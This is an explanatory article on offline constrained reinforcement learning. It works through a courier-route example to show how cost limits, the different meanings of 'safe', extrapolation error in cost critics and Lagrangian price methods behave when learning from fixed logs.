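# Offline constrained reinforcement learning: learning cost-limited policies from fixed datasets

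## Maximising reward under a cost limit from logged data alone

Offline constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions. It aims to maximise a reward while keeping a separately measured cost, such as collisions, fuel or breakdowns, under a limit. The learner works only from records of decisions that a person or an earlier controller has already made, and cannot try an action to see what happens.

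Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that makes decisions and an environment that those decisions affect. At each step the agent observes a *state*, meaning whatever about the present situation matters for the choice, and takes an *action*. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state; it may be random, giving each available action a probability. A run of steps from start to finish is an *episode*, or trajectory. In a Markov decision process the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the policy does not need to remember earlier steps.

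The agent aims for a large total reward over the episode. This total usually includes a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 15 steps counts as 0.86. We can interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. If episodes have a known length, γ can be 1.

To compare actions, a learner needs a forecast of what each one leads to. The Q-function gives the expected total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and a learned approximation of it goes by the name of *critic*. The usual way to train a critic is the *Bellman backup*, which uses one step of experience at a time:

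Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ the next state, and a′ the action the policy would take there. The same rule works for costs. If a step costs nothing, the critic's estimate of the next action's future cost is 0.5, and γ is 0.9, then the backup moves the estimate for the present action towards 0.45. Over many rounds, the cost of a late crash spreads back to the estimates for the early decisions that led to it. Murphy calls updating one estimate towards another bootstrapping. Its weakness is that a mistaken value at s′ spreads backwards as readily as a correct one.

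### The constrained problem and its offline form

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second signal, the *cost*, which is never negative and records harm or resource use at each step. It also adds a *cost limit* b. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

where E is the average over the randomness of the policy and the environment. A method for this problem typically trains two critics, one for reward and one for cost.

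Constrained methods keep the cost separate from the reward because subtracting it, which would give an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, requires fixing an exchange rate between the two in advance. Few operators could say how many minutes of travel time a collision is worth, but they can set a limit such as "no more than one incident in ten runs". *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gives the example of a driving controller that should be quick while also being safe, comfortable or fuel-efficient, where no single number obviously captures all of these goals.

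Papers differ in how they total the cost. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) discounts both reward and cost over an infinite horizon. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sums undiscounted costs over a finite episode, and much later work uses its datasets for testing. A cost of 1 at step 100 adds 1 to the undiscounted sum and about 0.37 to a sum discounted at 0.99, so a limit of 20, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which sum it applies to.

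In the offline form, the learner receives a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, c, s′), which record the state, action, reward, cost and next state. The rule that chose the logged actions is the *behaviour policy*. It need not be known, and it is often a mixture of several rules, such as those of different drivers or successive versions of a controller. Xu and colleagues estimate it by counting how often each action follows each state. They also allow the log to contain violations, as do Le and colleagues, who believed in 2019 that they were the first to study constrained learning from a fixed batch. Logs with no violations are also difficult to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this case, in which the learner has to work out what a violation looks like from a description of the constraint.

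People accept the ban on new trials because trials are dangerous or expensive. Xu and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms learn good policies only after millions of attempts in simulation, and attempts on that scale are not feasible with a self-driving car or an industrial plant. Constrained learning with trials doesn't solve this problem, because the common methods guarantee that the policy stays within the limit only once training has converged. Logged data often exists already, such as the driving data and power grid control policies that Le and colleagues mention.

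Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that offline training poses essentially no risk, because the agent never interacts with the real environment while it learns. The learned policy can still be unsafe when it is first deployed, and the agent has no way to catch its mistakes before then. An agent that can run trials discovers that it has overrated an action by taking it. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes both typical failures, unsafe policies and overly cautious ones, to value estimates biased by patchy data. The mismatch between what the log covers and what the new policy does is called distribution shift.

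### Three delivery routes

For example, a courier firm sends out a van each morning by one of three routes. Each episode is one choice of route, with a cost of 1 if the trip has an incident and 0 if not. The firm will tolerate an average of 0.1 incidents per episode, and it has records of 1,000 past trips.

| Route | Trips logged | Reward per trip | Incidents logged | Logged incident rate | True incident rate |
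|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 195 | 3 | 39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The learner sees every column except the last. The log happens to be accurate for A and B but is badly wrong for C, and the learner cannot tell which entries are accurate. Route C has a 40% incident rate, yet all five logged trips were free of incidents. The probability of this is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so it is unlikely but not extraordinary.

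Because there is one state and one step, discounting has no effect and the critics are averages for each route. Murphy calls this one-state case a bandit. By count, the behaviour policy took A 80% of the time, B 19.5% and C 0.5%. Copying it would give an average reward of 1.405 per trip at a logged rate of 0.047 incidents, which is less than half the limit.

Can the firm do better with A and B? Always taking A earns 1 and uses a tenth of the allowance. Always taking B earns 3 and breaks the limit twice over. The answer is to randomise. If the firm takes B with probability p and A otherwise, the expected cost is

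0.01(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.01 + 0.19p

and setting this equal to 0.1 gives p = 0.09/0.19, or 47.4%. The reward is 1 + 2p, which comes to 1.95. Somebody who knew the true rate of C would choose the same mix, since blending A with C up to the limit earns only 1.69.

The best policy here tosses a coin each morning, which is normal for constrained problems. For finite problems with K limits on long-run average cost, and under a condition on how the states connect, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that some optimal policy randomises in no more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a companion result for discounted totals, where randomisation adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. The firm has one constraint, so it needs one extra action, route B in addition to route A. In longer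 problems, the random choice can also be made before the episode starts. Le and colleagues draw one policy from a weighted set and follow it to the end.

A learner that treated every value in the table as accurate would have critics that assign C a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. It would therefore send every van that way and cause 0.4 incidents per trip, four times the limit.

### What "safe" can mean

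The A/B mix satisfies the CMDP's constraint but will still have an incident on one trip in ten. Whether that counts as safe depends on which of several requirements "safe" refers to.

An *expected-cost limit* is the constraint C(π) ≤ b above. It limits the average cost over many episodes, but not the cost of any single episode. The mix meets it exactly, with an expected cost of 0.1. Wachi and colleagues found in 2024 that most offline work used this version. Part of its appeal is that the total cost has the same form as the total reward, so the same methods handle both. It may also be the right constraint for a firm that insures a large fleet.

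A *chance limit* requires that the probability of an episode's total cost exceeding b must not exceed some tolerance. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. Limiting average energy use would not be enough, because the car could still run out on some trips. On the delivery routes, any incident puts a trip over a budget of 0.1, so the mix exceeds the budget on 10% of trips. That meets a tolerance of 10% but not 5%. To get down to 5%, the firm would have to cut route B to 21% of trips, and the reward would fall to 1.42.

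In a one-step problem where the cost is 0 or 1, the average cost equals the probability of an incident. In longer episodes the two can differ. Suppose one policy has a single incident in every tenth episode, and another has ten incidents in one episode out of every hundred. Both average 0.1 incidents per episode, so an expected-cost limit treats them alike. A chance limit that allows at most 5% of episodes to exceed a cost of 0.1 rejects the first policy and accepts the second. It counts bad episodes but ignores how bad they are, which may not be what a safety engineer wants.

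A strict enough limit on average cost also limits the chance of an unsafe episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost so that meeting the limit means keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below a small δ. An unsafe episode has at least one unsafe step, so the chance of such an episode is also at most δ (exactly without discounting, approximately with γ close to 1). But a policy can meet the chance limit without meeting the average limit. If it takes ten unsafe steps in 5% of its episodes and none in the rest, it meets a 10% chance limit but averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, five times what the average limit allows with δ = 0.1.

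A *state-wise constraint*, also called a hard constraint, allows no violation at any step of any episode. The usual notation is a function h of the state, where h(s) ≤ 0 means that s is safe. Because costs cannot be negative, the constraint can also be written as a cost limit of zero, C(π) = 0, as *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The A/B mix fails this constraint, and so does route A alone, with 8 incidents in 800 trips.

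Every route violates the state-wise constraint, so the firm's problem has no solution under it. The depot lies outside the *feasible region*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. Route C appears safe in the log only because the data is thin and happens to include no incidents on it. A learner that trusted the logged rates and applied the strictest requirement, zero incidents, would therefore pick C, the most dangerous route on the list.

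Lowering the budget of a loose requirement doesn't turn it into a strict one either. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a requirement similar to the state-wise one, where the running total of cost must stay within budget at every moment with certainty. They prove that policies optimal under expected-cost or chance limits can violate this requirement by an arbitrary amount, and that shrinking the budget until the violations stop can leave a policy arbitrarily far from the best. If the courier firm lowered its limit from 0.1 to 0.01, it could use only route A, and it would earn barely half the reward and still have an incident on one trip in a hundred.

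Claims of safety therefore need careful reading, because "safe" can have more than one meaning even within one paper. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, call an episode unsafe if its cost exceeds the budget and a policy safe if its *expected* cost is within it. Both usages are standard, and under them the courier's safe policy produces an unsafe episode every tenth morning. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) includes both an expected-cost limit and a state-wise function h in its formulation. If an offline paper doesn't say which kind of limit it uses, it is probably an expected-cost limit, though some 2026 papers have moved to zero violations.

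### Learning, estimating and certifying

The firm has three separate jobs. It has to *learn* a policy, which means choosing the proportions of A, B and C, and *estimate* what that policy will cost. If a regulator or an insurer is involved, it may also have to *certify* the policy by making a statement about its safety that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions.

In much of machine learning, checking a constraint is trivial. For a classifier, one can pass the data through it and count. Le and colleagues stress that this does not work for sequential decisions, because the log records what followed the behaviour policy's actions and the new policy will take different ones. Estimating the new policy's cost from such a log is a separate problem called *off-policy evaluation*. For the A/B mix, weighting each route's logged rate by its new share gives an estimate of 0.1. The same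 calculation also produces an estimate for any policy that relies heavily on route C, but that estimate is useless.

Certifying that a policy meets the limit is harder still, even for the mix. Route B has 195 logged trips, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 for its incident rate and about 0.014 for the cost of the mix. The learner chose the mix to have an estimated cost exactly at the limit of 0.1, so on this evidence the true cost is roughly as likely to be above 0.1 as below it. Although 0.1 is a good estimate of the cost, a firm that needed a guarantee of staying within the limit would have to use route B less.

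Haroon and Fleming certify their training data but not the policy trained on it. Using 200 yes-or-no judgements of whether an episode went over budget, they bound the share of unsafe episodes among those they select for training, and their procedure issues no certificate if the evidence does not support the bound. They measure the policy's cost by running it on benchmark tasks, which the courier firm cannot do.

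## Why cost estimates fail outside the data

The courier firm cannot run a new policy to measure its cost, so it has to estimate the cost from the log. For route C, the estimate is 0 but the true cost is 0.4. In larger problems, the log contains no examples of many actions, yet the critic, usually a neural network, still outputs a number for each of them. These numbers can be unrealistic because the data contains nothing to correct them, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *extrapolation error*.

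Extrapolation error does no harm as long as the new policy keeps to actions that the dataset covers well. But a policy can only improve on the logged behavior by acting differently, so training an improved policy always creates some distribution shift.

### How one bad estimate spreads

Fitting a critic to logged transitions fixes its outputs at the logged state-action pairs. Elsewhere, the outputs depend on how the network generalises, and some will be too high and others too low. The learner looks for a policy with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, so it tends to reject actions whose cost the critic overestimates and choose those whose cost it underestimates. The chosen actions therefore have underestimated costs on average, even if the critic's errors average zero over all actions.

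Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier decisions. In the backup for a logged step, the next action comes from the new policy, so it may not be in the log. Suppose every van first drives from a garage to the depot, and the log contains 1,000 of these drives, all without incident. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that takes route C from the depot, the backup for the drive is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The correct value is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Even with 1,000 logged drives, the error in the drive's estimated cost is nearly as large as the error in route C's.

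Without trials, the firm cannot correct either estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with online learning, where the danger comes from exploring.

Overestimated costs spread less than underestimated ones because a policy tends to avoid actions with large cost estimates, which keeps those estimates out of later backups (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*).

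### Three calculations

A route as dangerous as C has only a 7.8% chance of a clean record over five trips. If the firm has tried only one such route, it will probably see an incident and avoid it. If it has tried 20 such routes five times each, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 1 − 0.922²⁰, or about 80%. With ten trips per route, that chance falls to about 11%. A learner that compares logged incident rates with the limit will discard the routes with incidents and keep any with clean records. Problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, have far more than 20 rarely tried actions, although the cost estimates for neighbouring actions share much of their error and so do not count as separate draws.

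Selection biases the estimates even when neither action is dangerous. Take two actions with the same true cost, and suppose that the critic's estimate for each is either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability and independently. The lower estimate is 0.1 too high only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average error is therefore

0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.05

The minimum of the two estimates is biased, even though each estimate is unbiased. The bias disappears if the true costs differ by more than 0.2, because errors of this size cannot then change which action has the lower estimated cost.

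Offline algorithms often train two reward critics and use the lower value to counter overestimated rewards. Xu and colleagues' method does this for reward but not for cost, because the lower of two cost estimates would understate the cost.

Now suppose the learner takes this minimum at every backup. If the estimates at the next state already have a bias of b, the new estimate has a bias of 0.99(b − 0.05) when γ = 0.99. The bias stops growing when

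b = 0.99(b − 0.05), which gives b = −4.95

It reaches −0.47 after ten backups and −3.1 after a hundred.

An error of about 5 is much larger than common cost limits. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tests simulated robots that may exceed a speed threshold on 5 steps out of 1,000. Spread evenly and discounted at 0.99, those five violations add up to about 0.5, a tenth of the error. A true cost cannot be negative, so a designer might clip the critic's output at zero, but then every action would appear to have no cost.

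This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the two actions are tied at every state and that the errors are independent across states. Most constrained methods also minimise a blend of cost and reward, which weakens the selection for low cost, but the backup itself does not correct the bias.

State-wise constraints have the same problem. Methods for these constraints often train a hazard critic, which estimates the worst future violation instead of the total cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* warns that minimising this critic over all actions, including those not in the dataset, makes it underestimate hazard. The hazard backup never returns less than the current state's violation value, which prevents the critic from rating a crash as safe, but the critic can still underestimate the hazard of a state that is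 safe now and leads to a crash later.

### Why underestimated cost is worse than overestimated reward

Selection also inflates reward estimates. By the same calculation, the higher of two noisy reward estimates is 0.05 too high on average. Li and colleagues say that the Bellman update favours both overestimated reward and underestimated cost. The two errors have different consequences because the learner uses the estimates differently.

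Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates mainly need to rank the actions correctly, but the size of an error in a cost estimate matters because the learner compares the estimate with a fixed limit. If the firm's critic added 2 to the reward of every route, the best mix of A and B would stay the same. The table shows the firm's choice between A and B under the cost limit of 0.1 for three estimates of B's incident rate, whose true value is 0.20.

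| Estimated incident rate of B | Share of trips by B | Reward per trip | Estimated cost of the mix | True cost of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 47% | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 31% | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

If the critic overestimates B's incident rate by 0.1, the firm loses about a sixth of its reward. If the critic underestimates the rate by 0.1, the firm has twice as many incidents as it allows, even though it estimates that the policy exactly meets the limit.

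The ranking argument holds only when the reward error is about the same for every action. An overestimated reward for one rarely tried route changes the ranking, and the firm ends up with a poor policy. But the firm would see the shortfall in its first week's revenue, whereas it would learn about an underestimated cost from incidents.

The cost estimate also affects training. Many methods use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on cost that they raise when the estimated cost is above the limit and lower when it is below. Wu and colleagues point out that a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the limit, which moves the multiplier in the wrong direction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expect this to be harder to fix offline, where slightly underestimating cost can lead to unsafe behaviour and slightly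 overestimating it can lead to excessive caution. Updating the multiplier also requires a fresh cost estimate for each new policy. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such estimates as unstable and warn that their errors can carry over from one round to the next.

### Measurements of the bias

Wu and colleagues measured the underestimation directly. They trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored past experience, with a Lagrange multiplier to control the cost. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks shown, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did poorly at staying within the limit. They plot the gap but do not quantify it.

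Later experiments suggest that underestimating cost causes at least some of the violations. The proposed method adds a margin to the cost estimate when several critics disagree. Without this margin, violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the policy never settled within the limit.

Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two other constrained algorithms, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method with a more elaborate rule for adjusting the multiplier. They estimated the true cost from 1,000 episodes, and the critics consistently underestimated it across several environments. Both algorithms learn from data the current policy has just collected, so distribution shift between an old log and a new policy cannot be the main cause. Selecting among noisy estimates is enough to produce the bias.

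All of these experiments used online training, in which the agent continued to collect data and could correct its worst errors. The same algorithms would probably do no better on a fixed log, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that an offline critic underestimates cost for the same reason, and that bootstrapping makes the error worse. They support this with the inequality for noisy minima, but they don't compare a critic's estimate with the cost of running its policy. Measuring the difference on a fixed dataset would show how large the problem is in the offline setting.

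### Staying near the data and under the limit

The obvious defence is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, so that the critic rarely has to extrapolate. Xu and colleagues consider a simple version in which the learner trains a reward critic and a cost critic, then maximises estimated reward under two constraints. The estimated cost must be within the limit, and the *divergence* between the new policy and the behaviour policy, a measure of how different they are, must not exceed a small number ξ. Xu and colleagues argue that if the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, there may be no policy that meets both constraints.

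The two requirements are compatible in the firm's actual log. Copying the log gives 0.047 incidents per trip, well under the limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of divergence, is 0 for identical policies. The best mix of A and B has a divergence of 0.20 from the logged behaviour, and sending every van by route C has one of 5.3, so any modest ξ rules out an all-C policy.

Now suppose a hurried driver made most of the trips, and the log consists of 80% B and 20% A. Copying this mix averages 0.162 incidents per trip, which is over the limit. With ξ = 0.1, the learner can't reduce B's share below about 60%, which still averages 0.125 incidents, so no policy can both meet the limit and stay within ξ of the log. The best mix is 0.26 away from this log, so it is allowed with ξ = 0.3. Whether the two requirements conflict therefore depends on ξ as well as on the log, and a larger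 ξ allows more extrapolation error.

Keeping a policy close to the data guarantees little about its cost. Guo and colleagues prove that a policy near the behaviour policy costs at most as much as the behaviour policy plus a slack term. They take this to guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the behaviour policy, but that ignores the slack. The slack grows with the square root of the divergence and is divided by (1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step and a divergence of 0.01, the per-step cost alone contributes about 1,400 to the slack. The largest possible discounted cost is 100, so the bound is uninformative. Even with zero slack, a policy close to an unsafe behaviour policy could be just as unsafe.

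In their experiments, they trained a policy by behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions, on four simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. Its normalised costs, where 1 is the limit, were 4.4, 19.0, 12.1 and 5.4. Their own method, which penalises distance from the data without forbidding it and uses a deliberately high cost estimate, stayed under the limit on all four tasks. A safe policy can therefore sometimes be learned from a log full of violations. Lagrangian versions of older offline algorithms, which also keep the policy near the data, have a mixed record.

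### Deleting the unsafe data

If unsafe behaviour in the log causes the conflict, the learner could keep only the transitions from safe policies, an option Xu and colleagues consider. Both requirements can then hold, but the learner also loses the high-reward transitions. If the firm drops every trip by B and C, it is left with route A and earns 1 per trip instead of 1.95. Xu and colleagues say that a good learner should instead "stitch" together pieces of safe and unsafe behaviour. For example, it could combine a reckless driver's quick choice of roads with a careful driver's speed near schools.

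The firm could instead delete individual trips that had incidents. This is worse, because it removes the evidence about cost. B would keep 156 of its 195 trips, with no incidents and a reward three times that of A. Every route would then have a logged incident rate of zero, and the learner would send all the vans by route C, as before.

Some logs are already filtered in this way. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes robot data collection in which a person stops the robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. The last states before each stop involve no collision, but without the stop, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The data contains no violations, so a cost critic trained on it cannot learn that those states are dangerous.

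### When safety and reward agree

Xu and colleagues' objection to deletion assumes that unsafe behaviour earns more reward. Liu and colleagues propose a way to check this from the log. They take the best reward among episodes with a cost at or below the limit and subtract the best reward among episodes with a cost at or above it, and call the difference ε. If ε is large and positive, the most rewarding episodes are also safe, and the learner may be able to maximise reward and ignore the cost. In their experiments, standard offline algorithms with no constraint were safe and earned high rewards when ε was large, and did worse as ε got smaller. They caution that ε is comparable only between datasets for the same task.

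The firm's log shows how the check can fail. The best trip without an incident took route C and had a reward of 4, while the best trip with an incident took route B and had a reward of 3. So ε = +1, which suggests that the firm can ignore cost and maximise reward, but doing so would again send every van by route C. Liu and colleagues warn that in a highly random environment, the log may contain lucky episodes with high reward and low cost.

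If the rewards of A and B are swapped, so that A's reward is 3 and B's is 1, the safer of the two well-logged routes also has the higher reward. Taking A more often raises the reward and lowers the cost, and deleting every trip by B loses nothing. Route C still has a reward of 4 and no logged incidents, so a learner with no limit on divergence would still choose it every time. A learner that maximises reward with ξ = 0.25 uses route C on fewer than 5% of trips, and the true incident rate is about 0.03, well within the firm's limit.

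## Turning the constraint into a price on cost

Staying near the data limits how wrong a cost estimate can be, but it doesn't determine how much reward to give up for safety. A common approach is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward. If the courier firm subtracts λ for each incident, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, which any offline learner can work on. The firm then has to find the right value of λ.

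### The Lagrangian as a game

The *Lagrangian* of the constrained problem combines reward, cost and price in one number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The problem can be treated as a game in which a policy player chooses π to maximize L and a price player chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit b, the price player can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the price player can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R(π). A policy player who moves first will therefore choose the highest-reward policy within the limit, which solves the original problem.

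The opposite order is easier for a learner because, once the price player has fixed λ, the policy player's best reply solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Moving second never hurts the policy player, so the game's value is at least as high in this order. If the two values are equal, *strong duality* holds, and the learner can solve the constrained problem by finding the right price.

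The table shows what each route is worth to the firm, per trip, after paying for incidents.

| Price per incident | A | B | C at its logged rate | C at its true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 10.53 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4.00 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 4.00 | −4.00 |

With the true rates, C is the best route at prices below 5, B is best between 5 and about 10.5, and A is best above that. A and B tie when 1 − 0.01λ = 3 − 0.20λ, so λ = 2/0.19, or about 10.5. With the logged rates, C is best at any price because its estimated cost is zero, so raising the price adds no penalty.

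With only routes A and B available, a learner that picks a single route cannot find the best mix, which earns 1.95, at any price. Just below 10.5 it sends every van by B and breaks the limit, and just above 10.5 it sends every van by A and earns 1. If the firm could not randomise, the game would be worth 1 when the policy player moves first and 1.95 when the price player does, so strong duality would fail. Randomising closes the gap because the reward and cost of a mix are weighted averages of those of its parts. Le and colleagues allow random mixtures of policies for this reason.

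Strong duality also needs *Slater's condition*, which requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. Route A meets this condition, with a cost of 0.01 against a limit of 0.1. The condition also keeps the price finite, because the right price cannot exceed the reward that the safe policy gives up, divided by the gap between its cost and the limit. For route A this is 0.947/0.09, or 10.5, which is exactly the right price in this example. If the limit is zero, no policy can have a cost below it, and the price may have to rise indefinitely. Le and colleagues suggest raising the limit slightly when the condition fails.

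Every positive price is also the right one for some limit. At a price of 8, the firm would use B every day, which is the best policy for a limit of 0.2. An engineer who subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward is therefore solving a constrained problem, but doesn't know its limit in advance.

### Finding the price from a fixed log

Le and colleagues play the game in rounds, using only the logged data. They minimise a main cost instead of maximising a reward, so the formulas below have the opposite signs to theirs.

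Each round starts with the policy player's best reply to the current price, which they compute by *fitted Q iteration* (FQI). The learner starts with a random critic and calculates a target for every logged transition:

y = r − λc + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

It fits a new critic to these targets by least squares, recalculates the targets with the new critic, and repeats this K times. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

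The critic from FQI estimates reward and priced cost as a single number, but the price player needs to know the cost by itself. Le and colleagues introduced *fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) to estimate it. FQE is the same loop of regressions with a different target:

y = c + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The critic's value for the action π would take replaces the maximum over actions. The final critic, averaged over starting states, estimates C(π). A second run with r in place of c estimates R(π).

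The price player then updates λ by *exponentiated gradient*. Let z be the estimated cost minus the limit, η a learning rate, and B a cap on the price. With one constraint, the update is

λ ← B · λe^(ηz) / (λe^(ηz) + B − λ)

The price rises and falls like any Lagrange multiplier, but stays between 0 and B. With several constraints, each has its own price, and the prices sum to at most B. Le and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would lower the price after a violation.

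Suppose the firm deletes route C from its options and sets B = 20 and η = 1. At the starting price of 10, the learner chooses route B. It chooses B again in the next round, and the price climbs to 11.0. The learner then chooses A twice, and the price drops to 10.1. After that, it usually switches routes every round. The price never settles and no single round produces the right policy, but over many rounds B's share approaches 47.4%, where the rises and falls in the price cancel out. The algorithm therefore returns the average of all its policies, which means drawing one of them at random before each episode.

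To decide when to stop, the algorithm calculates the average policy's result under the price up to B that is worst for it, and the best result any policy could get under the average price. The value of the game lies between these two results, and the algorithm stops when they are within a tolerance ω of each other. This check requires another FQI run and two more FQE runs, so each round takes two runs of FQI and four of FQE. Le and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops within 16B²G² log(m + 1)/ω² rounds, where G is the largest possible constraint cost and m is the number of constraints. For the courier, with ω = 0.1, that is about 440,000 rounds, although the algorithm needed far fewer in their experiments.

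Reaching the tolerance shows only that the players are near equilibrium under the estimates, which may be wrong. If the firm puts route C back, FQI chooses it in every round, FQE estimates its cost as zero, and the price falls towards zero. With the same settings, the algorithm stops after 144 rounds and returns a policy that sends every van by route C. Route C has only five logged trips, and neither FQI nor FQE makes any allowance for so little data.

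### What the bound covers

Le and colleagues do bound how far the returned policy's true cost can exceed the limit. With high probability, the excess is at most

2(V + ω)/B + [√γ / (1 − γ)^1.5] · [√β · ε + 2γ^(K/2) V / √(1 − γ)]

Here V is the largest value a critic must represent, ε is the regression error, and β is an unknown constant that grows as the new policy's states and actions become rarer in the data.

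The term 2(V + ω)/B comes from capping the price at B. As printed, it doesn't shrink to zero as B grows, because V includes B times the largest constraint cost. The proof in the appendix gives a tighter version, in which the largest possible main objective replaces V. For the courier this objective is 4, so with B = 20 and ω = 0.1 the term is 0.41, four times the limit. Reducing it to 0.01 requires B = 820. But the amount of data the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of V, so a tenfold increase in B can multiply that amount by up to 10,000.

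The bound multiplies the regression error by √γ/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is about 995 at γ = 0.99. Even if the log matched the new policy perfectly (β = 1), a regression error of 0.001 would allow an excess cost of about 1. The last part of the bound shrinks as K grows, but at this discount it takes nearly 2,900 regressions per critic to reduce it to 1% of V.

The theorem also assumes that the critic's function class can represent every target exactly. The firm can't check this assumption and doesn't know β, so it can't use the bound as a certificate, but the bound does show how the algorithm's errors depend on the cap, the data and the discount. Le and colleagues' preprint introduced FQE as a way "to certify constraint satisfaction", whereas the abstract of the published version describes it as part of off-policy learning, a description that fits the theorem better.

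### Two control experiments

Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on FrozenLake, an eight-by-eight grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. They collected 5,000 trajectories and limited the probability of falling in to 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's rate. The gap between the two values closed quickly. When run, the learned policies always met the limit, and their performance approached that of an online learner trained without a constraint.

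This was an easy test of the price, because reaching the goal and avoiding holes hardly conflict. Falling into a hole ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, so a good unconstrained policy avoids holes anyway. The quality of the data is also unclear, because the main text describes a shortest-path policy with some random actions added, while the appendix describes random actions 95% of the time.

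In CarRacing, a harder test, the agent drives round a track using raw 96 by 96 pixel images and chooses from 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The log contained about 1,500 trajectories and 94,000 transitions from an online learner's randomised driving. Two constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane, each to about 75% of the online learner's level. Both conflict with speed, since a fast driver cuts corners and brakes hard.

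For the first several rounds, the average policy exceeded the braking limit. It later met both limits and drove about as well on the main objective as an online learner trained without constraints. Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed prices. Only about 10% of those policies met both limits, and none did when the learner was least-squares policy iteration. Small changes in price led to large changes in cost, which makes a fixed price hard to choose by hand.

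They suggest that an operator who wants a single policy can use the FQE estimates to pick the best one from the mixture. The courier firm would lose almost half its reward this way, because route A is the only policy in its mixture that meets the limit.

### Dropping the evaluation step

Le and colleagues' bound does not include the build-up of errors over rounds that Chemingui and colleagues warn about, because each round trains and evaluates a new policy from scratch. But running FQE four times per round is slow. Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, calls an offline learner once per round and has no separate evaluation step.

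In each round, O3SRL replaces every logged reward with

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)b)

and passes the relabelled data to an ordinary offline learner. The term (1 − γ)b spreads the limit over time: its discounted sum is b, so the value of a policy on the relabelled data is exactly the Lagrangian. A *no-regret* algorithm then sets the next price. Over many rounds, the average result of such an algorithm approaches that of the best single price in hindsight. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average policy and average price are close to an equilibrium of the game. The error is the offline learner's own error plus the average regret.

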